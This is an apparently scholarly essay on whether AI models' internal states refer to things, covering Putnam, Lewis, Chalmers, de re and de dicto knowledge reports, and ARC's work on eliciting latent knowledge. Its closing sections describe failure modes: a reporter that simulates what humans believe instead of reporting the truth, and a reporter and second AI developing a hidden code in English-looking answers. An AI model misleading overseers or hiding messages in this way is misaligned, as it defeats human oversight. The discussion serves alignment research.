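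Putnam also applied the argument to computers, because psychologists at the time thought of the mind as a computer with an internal language. A program for using such a language "refers only to what is inside the computer", so it is hard to see how the program could make the language's symbols refer to anything outside it.

He thought the mistake was to imagine a language whose use is completely settled but which still has no interpretation, so he did not conclude that "cat" might refer to dogs. On his view, understanding a language means knowing how to verify its sentences, and anyone who understands English can say that "cat" refers to cats. He therefore had to give up the idea that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. By this standard, a model that could check sentences only against other sentences would understand less than one that could open the vault.

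### Whether a causal link is just more theory

One reply is that diamonds cause people to use the word "diamond" and eggs do not. Appealing to the chains of speakers that link names to people is a version of this reply. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", and that the permutation applies to the new sentences too. Suppose the diamond caused an entry in the vault's log. If we move the referents as before and leave the log entry alone, "the diamond" refers to the egg, and "caused" applies to the egg and the entry. "The diamond caused the entry" therefore stays true, although the egg did not cause the entry.

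Lewis replies that this misunderstands what a constraint is. An interpretation must assign words to things that actually stand in the causal relation, and making our theory of causation true is not enough. The diamond, not the egg, caused the entry, whatever anyone's words mean. The sceptic can then ask what "caused" refers to in that sentence, and ask the same about every answer. Lewis grants that the sceptic wins the debate under those rules, but thinks this has no bearing on whether the causal account is true.

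Lewis seems right about this, because something can cause a network's activations even if the network lacks the word "cause", just as a thermometer can respond to temperature without a theory of it.

The causal reply helps with a neural network only if a causal chain actually runs from diamonds to the relevant internal states, and something picks out the diamond from everything else on that chain. Putnam noticed this difficulty for humans: the main cause of most people's beliefs about electrons may be textbooks. The problem is much worse for a model trained on text, because text is the immediate cause of everything it learned. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed restricting which types of causal chain count. Such a restriction has to exclude the books and the camera picture as referents while keeping the diamond. Causation therefore rules out the egg fairly easily, but it alone doesn't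 settle whether the referent is the diamond or its picture.

### Natural classes and simple translations

Lewis preferred a different constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill. The minority of classes that reflect real similarities in nature are more eligible than the rest to be what words refer to. The coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe together make up an object of sorts, but it is a poor candidate for what an ordinary word refers to. The best candidates are the fundamental properties that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. The longer the chain of definitions connecting another class to these properties, the less eligible that class is. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making the speaker's beliefs true and assigning eligible referents.

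Putnam called talk of elite classes "spooky". Lewis answered that physicists already claim to discover which properties are special. A more troublesome objection is that ordinary words may not have short definitions in physical terms. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that many of them might need definitions like that of "grue", a word philosophers invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

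In the three-object world, Lewis's constraint counts against the permuted scheme in the table, because the egg and the diamond are not in the same place. But suppose we swap only the diamond and the key. Both are in the vault, so "is in the vault" keeps its ordinary extension, and naturalness gives no reason to reject the swap. Adding "sparkles" for the diamond and "opens the lock" for the key does not help, because the two predicates can trade extensions. A larger theory makes such swaps harder, because each new predicate must also move to something natural. The reply therefore needs a network with many connected states and someone who interprets them together, so one probe for one word would not be enough.

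Naturalness gives some reason to interpret the network's states as being about diamonds rather than about the camera's picture. Diamonds are a kind of carbon crystal, while "whatever makes this patch of the image sparkle" covers glass, doctored film and much else. But if the network's states stay the same every time a fake replaces the diamond, the picture interpretation makes more of those states accurate. Lewis would have to weigh this accuracy against the greater naturalness of diamonds, and he admits that the trade-off is vague.

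One could also prefer the interpretation with the simplest translation from words or internal states to things. The simplicity of the theory itself doesn't favor any scheme, since its sentences are the same on all of them. In English, "'the diamond' refers to the diamond" is shorter than a list of replacements. But in a language whose words already had the permuted meanings, the permuted scheme would be shorter to state. Simplicity can therefore select an interpretation only if there is a preferred vocabulary for measuring it. Lewis's chains of definition supply one if he is right about natural properties.

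For a neural network, one might measure how much computation the translation takes, which is at least a fact about the machine. But the easiest translation to compute need not be the intended one, and a reporter trained on limited examples could learn a scrambled translation.

### Whether matching structures are enough

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick thinks researchers should study the structure of a model's representations to find out whether they are grounded. The permutation argument seems to rule this out, because a permutation that moves every relation along with the objects preserves the structure. The mathematician Max Newman made a similar objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. He argued that if one may choose the relations freely, any collection of enough things can have any structure.

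Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, answers that one may not choose them freely. One can treat a language model's list of numbers for each word as a point in a space with a fixed measure of distance. Suppose "diamond" and "egg" are 2 apart, "egg" and "key" are 3 apart, and "diamond" and "key" are 4 apart. If another system has points for the same three things at the same distances, only one of the six ways to pair its points with the model's preserves all three distances. Two pairings would work if two of the distances were equal, and all six would work if all three were equal.

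Researchers have matched real models in this way. Some early methods needed a few dozen known pairs, such as numbers or loan words, to align the vocabularies of two languages. Later methods needed no known pairs. They trained one network to map the first language's points onto the second's, and another to distinguish the mapped points from the second language's actual points. Søgaard also cites work by Li and colleagues that aligned vision models with language models with very little supervision, although the two kinds of model had different designs, data and training tasks.

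Søgaard argues that if language models had learned only how words relate to other words, one could not extract a bilingual dictionary from them without supervision. This does not seem to follow. English and German speakers talk about similar things in similar ways, so two models of how they talk could have matching structures even if neither model referred to anything. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* gives the example of "dragon", which is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the Portuguese translations of these words are close to each other too, even though there are no dragons. The match between vision and language is better evidence of a connection to the world, but images of dragons are also close to images of serpents.

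Søgaard distinguishes weak reference, to some representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself, and claims only that the evidence supports the weak kind. This limit is sensible because alignment can show that a language model's state for "diamond" occupies the same position as a vision model's state for pictures of diamonds, but for the state to refer to diamonds, something must also connect one of the systems to diamonds.

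Structure can fix most of what a network's states refer to only if the structure has few symmetries, the network uses the distances between its states when it draws inferences, and a few states already have their reference. Søgaard cites evidence that models use such distances to draw analogies. The early alignment methods suggest that a few dozen fixed points can be enough for a vocabulary of general words, but they would not distinguish one diamond from another of the same cut. Søgaard suggests that structure fixes the reference of words such as colour terms, while chains of speakers fix that of proper names.

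### Radical interpretation and thought logging

The replies to Putnam suggest that an interpreter should look at more than the truth of sentences. Donald Davidson, who gave radical interpretation its name in 1973, limited the interpreter to behaviour. His interpreter starts with no knowledge of what a speaker means or believes, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right. But every permuted scheme makes the speaker right equally often, so the interpreter cannot use this assumption to choose among them. Lewis's interpreter may also look inside Karl's head and trace causal links to his surroundings.

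Chalmers proposes a computational version for AI, in which the task is to work out what a network believes and wants from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. He calls this propositional interpretability, because beliefs and desires are attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that the diamond has gone. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active isn't enough, since the system might be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because the system might believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it.

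Chalmers's central challenge is thought logging, which means building a second system that records these attitudes as they occur. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The logger could instead record only active judgements, or answer queries about particular topics. Lewis thought that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task because nobody has all the facts about a brain, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system.

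They also need a theory of what gives internal states their content. According to Chalmers, most theories rely on information, use or both. On an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those of training. On a use principle, a state represents a thing if it drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Researchers found evidence of both kinds for one internal feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it activated the feature, and when the researchers amplified the feature, the model kept talking about the bridge. Other bridges could also activate the feature, so it is not clear that it represented only the Golden Gate Bridge.

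Information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition and democracy. Use works better for those, but Chalmers notes that it often leaves many indeterminacies. For example, if amplifying a state in a text-only model makes the model output "diamond" more often, this connects the state to a word, and the permutation argument still applies to what that word refers to. A model that locks the vault's door provides better evidence, because the lock affects the vault's contents regardless of what anyone calls them.

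### Narrow and wide content

If externalism is true, a thought logger that reads only a network's internals cannot determine everything the network's states are about. Chalmers offers three ways to deal with this.

The first option is to give the interpreter facts about the environment, but it may be unclear in advance which facts matter, and some may be unknown. The second is to log only narrow content, which depends on internal states alone, and omit wide content, which also depends on the surroundings. A person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth share the narrow content of their "water" thoughts but not the wide content. The third is to use environmental facts where they are available and descriptions where they are not. The log might then contain "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

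Narrow content also weakens an objection that Søgaard makes to theories on which training history creates reference. Suppose developers fine-tune a copy of a model, but the model already performs so well that its weights don't change. On some theories, only the fine-tuned copy refers to things. People might then share thousands of identical files, only some of which contain states that refer. Søgaard finds this absurd, but it is less so if all the copies share their narrow content and differ only in wide content, as the duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth do.

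Chalmers thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes. The vault's operators could use it to learn whether a model is about to lock the doors, but not whether the object the model represents itself as guarding is the real diamond, since a perfect fake could produce the same internal states. The permutation argument also still applies to descriptions to some extent, because somebody has to interpret "clear", "liquid" and "here".

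### How much indeterminacy remains

The permutation argument applies to English and to any code in the brain as much as to a neural network. If it showed that a model's states could not refer determinately to diamonds, it would show the same about a jeweller's thoughts. It is better read as refuting the idea that truth alone fixes reference. So even a perfect score on a test of true and false sentences cannot by itself show what a model's words, or the states behind them, refer to.

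None of the replies removes all indeterminacy, even in what people's words refer to. Lewis thought that rabbit stages and attached rabbit parts were at most slightly less eligible than rabbits. He also accepted Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newton's physics, which has more than one equally good candidate referent. Few of us would conclude that Newton had no beliefs about mass.

Reference is probably even less determinate for a model trained on text. A jeweller can pick up the diamond and scratch glass with it, which distinguishes it from its picture and from what people write about it. Chalmers calls it "tricky" whether a pure language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world. Cameras, tools and training on the results of actions should reduce this extra indeterminacy, provided that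 they expose the model to cases that distinguish the candidate referents.

Some candidate interpretations are more worrying for the operators than others. Under the scheme that replaces the diamond with the egg, "The diamond is in the vault" is true in exactly the same circumstances as under our own scheme, so anyone who relies on the sentence will never go wrong. Under the interpretation that replaces the diamond with its picture, the sentence stays true if the diamond is stolen but the picture doesn't change. Experiments can detect the second difference, for example by swapping the diamond for a fake and checking whether the internal state changes.

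Two names for the same thing also still share a referent after any permutation. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to the same man, every permutation assigns both names the same replacement, and "Superman is Clark Kent" stays true. Lois still treats the two names differently, so even a complete account of what her words refer to would leave out part of what she believes.

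## Logical analysis of knowledge reports: de re and de dicto

To report what Lois believes, one has to distinguish her way of representing the man from the speaker's. Logicians do this by where they put the description. Let K stand for "the model knows that", P for a property, and "the F" for a description such as "the head of security". "The model knows that the F is P" then has two logical forms:

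- De dicto: K P(the F)
- De re: ∃x (x = the F ∧ K P(x))

Here ∃x means "there is something, x, such that", and ∧ means "and". The description comes after K in the de dicto form, where it is part of what the model knows. In the de re form it comes before K, and any other true description of the same thing could replace it without changing whether the report is true.

### Worlds that a knower leaves open

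Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, traces the standard account of K to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who in 1962 treated knowledge as the elimination of uncertainty. On this account, an agent's knowledge rules out some of the ways things might be, called possible worlds, and leaves the others open. The agent knows a sentence if and only if the sentence is true in every open world. The actual world is always open, since nobody can know something false.

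A description can pick out different people in different worlds. Naumov and Ovchinnikova (2023), in *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting*, give truth conditions for names that behave in this way, and the same conditions work for descriptions:

- De dicto: in every open world, whoever is the F in that world is P there.
- De re: in every open world, the one who is the F in the actual world is P there.

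Neither condition entails the other. Cohen, Tang and Wang (2021) give an example with two objects, two worlds and an agent who cannot tell which world is actual. The name *a* stands for the first object in one world and for the second object in the other. In each world, only the object that *a* stands for is P. The agent knows that *a* is P, because this is true in both worlds, but there is no object that it knows to be P. The opposite case arises if the first object is P in both worlds, the second is P in neither, and the reference of *a* still varies between worlds. If *a* actually stands for the first object, the agent knows of that object that it is P, but does not know that *a* is P.

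The de re and de dicto readings coincide if the agent knows who the F is, which Hintikka wrote as ∃x K(x = the F). The description then picks out the same individual in every world compatible with what the agent knows. For belief, the agent must also be right about who the F is, because a false belief can rule out the actual world.

If there is a particular person whom the agent knows to be a thief (de re), the agent also knows that someone is a thief (de dicto), but the converse doesn't hold. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic for Epistemic Social Network Dynamics (Extended Version)* (Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig, 2019) therefore describes de re statements as generally stronger. This doesn't carry over from sentences about "someone" to sentences about "the F".

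Naumov and Ovchinnikova also proved that neither kind of knowledge can be defined in terms of the other. Even a complete thought log that recorded only de dicto knowledge could therefore fail to determine what a system knows about particular things.

### Knowing who someone is

Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig illustrate Hintikka's formula with two thieves code-named "Tokyo" and "Berlin". A police officer has heard the names but cannot match them to people. "Tokyo" names one thief in the actual world and the other in a world the officer considers possible, so the officer does not know who Tokyo is.

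According to Wang, Hintikka held that there is more than one way to draw the lines that identify a person in one possible world with a person in another. At a party, you might know who Bill is because you can point at him. You might also know who he is because you know that he is the mayor, even if you couldn't find him in the room. Hintikka called the lines perspectival in the first case and public in the second. *Epistemic Logic of Know-Who* (2020) cites work by Maria Aloni that lets the logic represent such a choice by adding sets of names or concepts for identifying things.

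A model with a camera might know who the thief is in the sense that it can follow him from frame to frame, but not in the sense that it can match him to a name on the payroll. An overseer who asks "Does the model know who did it?" needs to say which sense they mean.

Hintikka also required that the answer to a "who" question be one the questioner can use. If you ask who gave the first speech, "the first speaker" is a true answer, but you still don't know who it was. Wang notes that it is debatable whether this requirement applies in most contexts.

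### Ortcutt and the shortest spy

Quine thought it a "dubious business" to let a quantifier outside a belief report bind a variable inside it, as happens with x in the de re form. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), he imagines that Ralph has several times seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and believes that the man is a spy. Ralph has also heard of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach and believes is no spy. Both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt, and Quine asks whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy.

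Quine did not want to give up such questions, because he saw a "vast" difference between believing that there are spies and believing of someone that he is a spy. He therefore treated de re belief as a relation between a believer, a property and a thing. On this account, Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy and also believes Ortcutt not to be a spy. He does not contradict himself, because it doesn't follow that he believes Ortcutt to be both.

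The possible-worlds condition above cannot give this result as it stands. If Ortcutt both was and wasn't a spy in every world that Ralph left open, there would be no open worlds, and Ralph would believe everything. We have to trace Ortcutt through the worlds in two ways, as the man in the hat and as the man at the beach. So the truth of a de re report can depend on how the believer identifies the thing, even though the report doesn't mention it.

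Quine also thought that a de re belief report generally follows from a de dicto one, an inference he called exportation. In *Quantifying In* (1968), the philosopher David Kaplan showed that exportation yields de re reports too easily. Suppose Ralph believes that no two spies are the same height. He concludes that one spy is the shortest, and so he believes that the shortest spy is a spy. If there is a shortest spy, exportation implies that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, even though he suspects no one in particular.

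Kaplan allowed exportation only from a name that represents a person to the believer. He used "name" broadly, to include descriptions and clusters of images. A name represents a person *x* to Ralph if and only if

1. the name denotes *x*,
2. it is a name *of x* for Ralph, which means that *x* played a significant part in how Ralph acquired it, and
3. it is sufficiently vivid, which means that Ralph has a detailed enough conception of its bearer.

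Kaplan used pictures to explain the difference between the first two conditions. A photograph is of the person who stood in front of the camera, even if it looks more like someone else. "The shortest spy" denotes someone, but that person had no part in Ralph's use of the phrase, so it fails the second condition. Kaplan illustrated the third condition with Sherlock Holmes at the scene of a crime. The murderer caused the evidence in front of Holmes, so "the murderer" meets the first two conditions as soon as Holmes sees the body. But we wouldn't yet say that there is someone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer, because such a belief should lead to an arrest.

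Kaplan let the degree of vividness required depend partly on one's interests, and a case in Chisholm (1976), *Knowledge and Belief*, suggests he was right. A lieutenant believes that the shortest man in the platoon should go first. He doesn't know that a new man, Shorty, has just joined. The sergeant tells Shorty, "The Lieutenant believes it is best that you go first." Shorty might object that the lieutenant has never heard of him. Chisholm was inclined to agree, but granted that the sergeant's remark was good enough for practical purposes.

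A probe of a model's activations could in principle provide evidence for one of Kaplan's conditions on a de re claim, vividness, because he made it depend only on the believer's current mental state. The other two conditions depend on facts outside the network. A predictor that has learned only the rule "whoever disables the alarm will take the diamond" is like Ralph with his shortest spy. It can't know anything about the person who disables the alarm, in Kaplan's sense, until it has had some contact with him.

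### Pierre and the problem of translation

The Ortcutt case depends on two descriptions of one man. In *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979), Kripke produced a similar puzzle without swapping one name for another in a belief report. He used two seemingly obvious principles. The first, disquotation, is that normal speakers believe what they sincerely and reflectively assent to. The second, translation, is that a true sentence remains true when translated into another language.

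Pierre grows up in France, speaks only French, and hears that a city called Londres is beautiful. He says, "Londres est jolie." He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating anything, and says, "London is not pretty." He never realises that Londres is London, and he still stands by what he said in French. Does he believe that London is pretty?

Kripke considered four answers. We could disregard what Pierre says in French, but he hasn't changed his mind about anything since he left France. We could disregard what he says in English, but he uses English as his neighbours do. If an electric shock erased his memories of France, we would have to agree that he believes, as they do, that London is not pretty, and losing memories cannot have given him that belief. If we disregard both, we face both problems. If we accept both, he has contradictory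 beliefs, yet he could be a leading logician and still be unable to find the mistake, because he lacks information.

Replacing the names with descriptions doesn't help either. Pierre might identify each city as the capital of England but think that "Angleterre" and "England" name different countries.

Some philosophers reply that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, as *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* notes. This is reasonable, but Kripke also gave a harder version of the puzzle. Suppose Pierre merely declines to assent to "London is pretty", and we treat declining to assent as a sign that someone lacks the belief. We then have to say both that he believes London is pretty and that he does not. The contradiction is now in our own account, so admitting that people can be inconsistent doesn't remove it.

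A reporter that translates a predictor's internal states into English could run into the same problem. Suppose one state tracks a man through camera frames and another tracks the same man through badge records. The reporter might correctly translate both as being about "the head of security", and say that the predictor believes he is in the vault and believes he is at his desk. An overseer might conclude that the predictor is broken, when it has only failed to link the camera frames to the badge records. Kripke noted that we can fully describe Pierre's situation by saying what he believes about the city he calls "Londres" and what he believes about the city he calls "London". He insisted that this doesn't settle whether Pierre believes London is pretty, but an overseer would often find such a description more useful than an answer to that question.

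### The man in the red coat

Suppose the predictor represents "the man in the red coat takes the diamond". The man is Hale, the head of security. The predictor has followed him on camera all evening, but it has no information about his job. Another man, Reed, is also in the building. The predictor knows that one of the two is the head of security and that only the head of security carries the master key. It leaves two worlds open:

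- World 1, the actual world: Hale wears the red coat and takes the diamond. Hale is the head of security.
- World 2: Hale wears the red coat and takes the diamond. Reed is the head of security.

| "The predictor knows that the head of security ..." | De dicto | De re |
|---|---|---|
| "takes the diamond" | false | true |
| "wears the red coat" | false | true |
| "carries the master key" | true | false |
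| "is in the building" | true | true |
| "does not take the diamond" | false | false |

The report about the master key is true de dicto because whoever is head of security carries the key in both worlds. It is false de re because Hale carries it only in World 1.

Suppose an overseer asks, "Does the predictor know that the head of security takes the diamond?" On the de dicto reading, the true answer is "no". The overseer might think this clears Hale and put him in charge of the search, even though the predictor has been tracking him as he carries the diamond. On the de re reading, the true answer is "yes", and the overseer would rightly suspect Hale. But this answer could mislead an overseer who wants to know what the system will do next. The system might still propose calling the head of security for help, since in World 2 that would bring Reed.

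The table also depends on how the predictor identifies the thief. If it had only a text log that mentioned a man in a red coat, it could not rule out worlds in which Reed wore the coat and took the diamond. Hale would no longer be the thief in every open world, so the de re report about the theft would be false. The report would be true again if we traced "the man in the red coat" from world to world, regardless of who he otherwise is. Kaplan would ask whether a red coat identifies someone vividly enough, and it probably doesn't for the purpose of an arrest.

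### How people judge belief reports

Overseers will interpret such reports the way they ordinarily interpret reports of belief. *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports* (Zhang and Davidson, 2024) measured how people do this in three experiments with English speakers from the United States. Each participant read four short stories and rated sentences about them on a five-point scale from "highly disagree" to "highly agree".

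In one story, Julie is judging a poetry competition and believes that a particular poem will win. She thinks Nicole wrote it, but Elizabeth did. Some participants rated "Julie believes that Nicole's poem will win the competition", which is true de dicto. Others rated the same sentence with "Elizabeth's poem", which is true de re. In another version, Julie doesn't know who wrote the poem. In a third, she has no particular poem in mind but believes that whatever Elizabeth submitted will win.

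| Experiment | Comparison | Participants analysed | Difference in agreement (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | De dicto over de re, when Julie is wrong about the author | 51 | 1.66 (0.16 to 3.12) |
| 2 | De dicto (whatever Elizabeth submitted) over de re (author unknown to Julie) | 60 | 0.83 (−0.18 to 1.76) |
| 3 | De re when Julie doesn't know the author, over de re when she is wrong | 54 | 1.21 (0.15 to 2.71) |

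The differences are measured on the statistical model's scale, not the five-point scale. In the first experiment, participants overwhelmingly accepted the de dicto sentences. They mostly accepted the de re sentences too, but about a quarter of the de re ratings were "highly disagree". The second experiment found no clear difference between the readings. In the third, 9 of the 54 participants chose "highly disagree" for both of their de re sentences when the believer was wrong, compared with 1 when the believer simply didn't know.

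People generally accept a de re report about a believer who lacks the speaker's description, but they are divided when the believer has a false competing description. How divided they were varied considerably between stories, and four stories are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable.

If people judge reports about models in the same way, most overseers who knew all the facts would accept "The predictor believes that the head of security takes the diamond" in the case above. If the predictor had wrongly identified Hale as a cleaner, some would call the same sentence plainly false. But real overseers usually don't know all the facts. Zhang and Davidson distinguish judging whether a sentence fits a known story from working out what someone means by it, and their experiments tested only the first. Their results don't show which reading an overseer would choose without knowing the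 story.

### What a knowledge report must specify

Someone who says "the model knows that *p*" should say which descriptions in *p* are the model's and which are their own. For each description of their own, they should also say how the model identifies what it describes. In the vault example, they could say, "The model knows that the man it is following on camera takes the diamond. He is the head of security, but the model doesn't know that." This is clumsy, but it answers the overseer's question on both the de re and de dicto readings.

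Predicting what a model will do mostly requires the de dicto reading, which uses the model's own descriptions. Chalmers points out that reports of beliefs and desires are useful because they let us predict action, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows interpretationists in ascribing beliefs on that basis. Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, give the example of an autopilot that slows down for someone attending an AI conference. The autopilot knows that there is a person on the road, and anyone who thought it braked for conference attendees would predict its behaviour badly. When it hears a siren, it knows that there is a police car behind it, though perhaps not which car. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also warns that a change of context can easily change a language model's beliefs,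 so such predictions may hold only for the conversation in which we tested them.

The de re reading is better for learning about a particular thing in the world. An overseer who asks about Hale wants whatever information the model has about him, under any description, and can supply his name and job themselves. On either reading, the overseer can conclude from a "yes" that the head of security is a thief, since knowledge implies truth. But a "no" on the de dicto reading can leave the overseer unaware of everything the model has learned about Hale as the man in the red coat.

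Whether blame depends on de re or de dicto awareness varies with the rule that somebody broke. Naumov and Pavlova imagine one rule that requires robots of a certain series to introduce themselves to any guard who becomes aware of them, and another that requires guards to report any sighting of that series. The robot must introduce itself even if the guard doesn't know its series, so the first rule requires only de re awareness. A guard who fails to report the robot has broken the second rule only if the guard knew that it belonged to that series.

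The same issue arises in criminal law. Zhang and Davidson discuss a US statute against making documents unavailable for "an official proceeding". On the de re reading, the accused must have had a particular proceeding in mind, while on the de dicto reading they need only have intended to obstruct whatever proceeding might come.

Suppose the vault's system opens the door for Hale. If it was told never to let anyone leave with the diamond, it knowingly disobeyed, because it knew that this man had the diamond. But if it was told to alert the police whenever it learned of a theft by senior staff, it did not knowingly disobey by failing to call them, because it did not know that he was senior staff. One could still blame the developers for not giving it the staff list.

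## Theoretical analyses of training a reporter to state what a model believes

Overseers who want to know what a model believes, and under which descriptions, would like a reporter they can ask. Developers have to train the reporter on answers from people, who can supply them only when they can tell what happened. The theoretical work on this problem is about what the reporter will do when people can't tell what happened.

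ARC treats the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation in which the method fails. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they find one such situation, even an unlikely one, because they want a method that still works when AI systems are far more capable than people. Their counterexamples show what could go wrong, but not how likely it is.

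### Why training may produce a human simulator

The direct translator and the human simulator score equally well in training only if the teacher, who labels the cases, makes no mistakes. The teacher works from the video and the actions, and the human simulator copies this process exactly. When the teacher mislabels a case, the human simulator therefore reproduces the mistake and scores better than the direct translator.

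One way to try to get better labels is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the video, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that people might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives wrong answers in training. But another bad reporter could check for all 100 flaws and get every training answer right. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands.

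AI assistants might help people learn that physics. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that the assistants are honest and competent, but still find a counterexample. Gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may discover useful regularities with less compute than any science people can follow. Training a system to explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more compute than training one to predict the fold. With the same compute, the predictor could then know things that even the best-assisted people do not, and a reporter that imitated those people would leave those things out.

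### Ontology mismatch

People could instead adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the video, without first working out the science behind it. But this model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and people could then use it to label only the video. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or system uses to represent the world.

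A predictor might represent only atoms where people see solid objects. It might also use principles that don't refer to individual people to forecast how a society will behave. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, where a predictor relies on a complicated set of correlations that people have no words for.

Ontology identification has to find the right translation despite such mismatches. Their intuition is that the predictor and the human both forecast well because their models correspond to reality in some way. The right translation would go from the predictor's variables to reality, and from there to the human's variables. They admit that they can't state this precisely. The standard is in effect externalist, since it depends on what the predictor's states correspond to outside the computer, and the training answers don't guarantee that the reporter will meet it.

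Ontology mismatch also weakens an otherwise attractive remedy, penalising complicated reporters. A direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's representations, whereas a human simulator has to model human reasoning as a whole. But the translator grows as the predictor's ontology moves further from the human's, while the simulator's size depends only on the human. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy if the predictor represents solid bodies, harder if it represents molecules, and harder still if it represents fields. If the predictor is alien enough, the simulator is simpler than the translator, and the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

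A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. The penalty helps only if the training questions are hard enough for this reuse to save time. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone could build such a dataset.

### Any interpretation that makes the answers true

A translator is a reporter that links the words in each question to states in the predictor's network and answers "yes" if the resulting claim holds there. Guaranteeing that training produces a translator would not solve the problem, for the same reason that true sentences do not fix what words refer to.

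In logical terms, the teacher's answers are a set of sentences, and the predictor's internal states are the domain, the things the words may refer to. Training searches for an interpretation, an assignment of words to states, that makes as many of the sentences true as possible. The intended interpretation links "the diamond" to the predictor's representation of the diamond. A scrambled translator uses a different interpretation that fits the answers at least as well.

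In this small example, the teacher watches each video and then answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" The last three columns show how a translator would answer if it linked "the diamond" to the predictor's state for the diamond, for an egg in the same vault, or for the diamond's picture on camera.

| Run | What happens | Teacher | Diamond state | Egg state | Picture state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
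| 1 | Nothing moves | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | A thief empties the vault | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | A cook takes only the egg | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | A thief leaves a perfect fake | yes | no | yes | yes |

All three translators fit the first two runs. Run 3 rules out the one about the egg. In run 4 the teacher is wrong, so training penalises the translator about the diamond, which is the only one that is right, and favours the one about the picture. If developers discard run 4 because they suspect a mistake, the translators about the diamond and the picture fit the remaining runs equally well.

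A person who translates between two human languages can get feedback from speakers of both. Only the teacher corrects the reporter, because the predictor gives no feedback when the reporter mistranslates it.

More questions help rule out scrambled translators that fit by coincidence, like the one about the egg, but they help less with the others. If two parts of the network have exactly the same structure, a translator can swap them without changing any answer. Held-out test questions may not expose a scrambled translator either, because an interpretation that makes a set of sentences true also makes true everything that follows logically from them. And if the predictor models what people will think, a translator can also be a human simulator, because it can link "the diamond is in the vault" to the state that represents the guard's opinion.

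### Gödelizers and limits on size

In 1929, Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the logic of words such as "every", "some" and "not", has an interpretation that makes all of them true. Logicians have since found general methods for constructing one. A reporter could use such a method by first working out what the teacher would say, then constructing an interpretation of the predictor's states on which that answer is true. This reporter, a "Gödelizer", needs consistent answers and enough distinct states, but a large network has plenty of states for questions about a vault. It could also map words to states differently in each run, so that "the diamond" refers to one state in one run and to an unrelated state in the next.

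The second step seems pointless because the reporter already has its answer after the first. Even a mild penalty on size or computing time should remove the extra work and leave an ordinary human simulator. A reporter might conceivably learn to construct suitable interpretations without modelling the teacher, but someone would have to demonstrate this before it became a separate concern. Gödelizers are more useful as an objection to a proposed safeguard. If developers require only that the reporter's answers be true on some interpretation of the network, any answers can meet this requirement.

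A limit on size is a stronger requirement. Suppose the reporter must use one fixed dictionary, which links each of 20 words to one of about a million (2²⁰) states. There are (2²⁰)²⁰ = 2⁴⁰⁰ such dictionaries. If a wrong dictionary has a 1/2 chance of matching each of the teacher's answers, and the matches are independent, then the expected number of wrong dictionaries that match *k* answers is at most

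2⁴⁰⁰ × 2⁻ᵏ = 2⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

After 420 answers, this is about one in a million. So the argument that truth is easy to obtain fails against a small reporter if the scrambled interpretations fit only by chance.

The picture matches the teacher's answers because the teacher is looking at it, so more answers of this kind will never rule it out. The 20-word limit on the dictionary may also exclude the reporter we want. If the predictor has no single state for the diamond, a dictionary that small cannot express the direct translation, and a looser limit may allow the human simulator again.

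### Interventions and training history

Developers can look at more than a reporter's answers. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, with 32 main prizes and 24 honourable mentions. A proposal could win by getting around every counterexample ARC had already listed, and ARC then described a new counterexample to each family of winners.

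The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers helped a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations. The counterexample was that the reporter and the second AI could develop a code. People can't check the reporter's answers about details the camera doesn't show, so the reporter could use them to pass on information about something else. The answers would look like English, but the two systems would use the words in a way that had little to do with what they mean to us.

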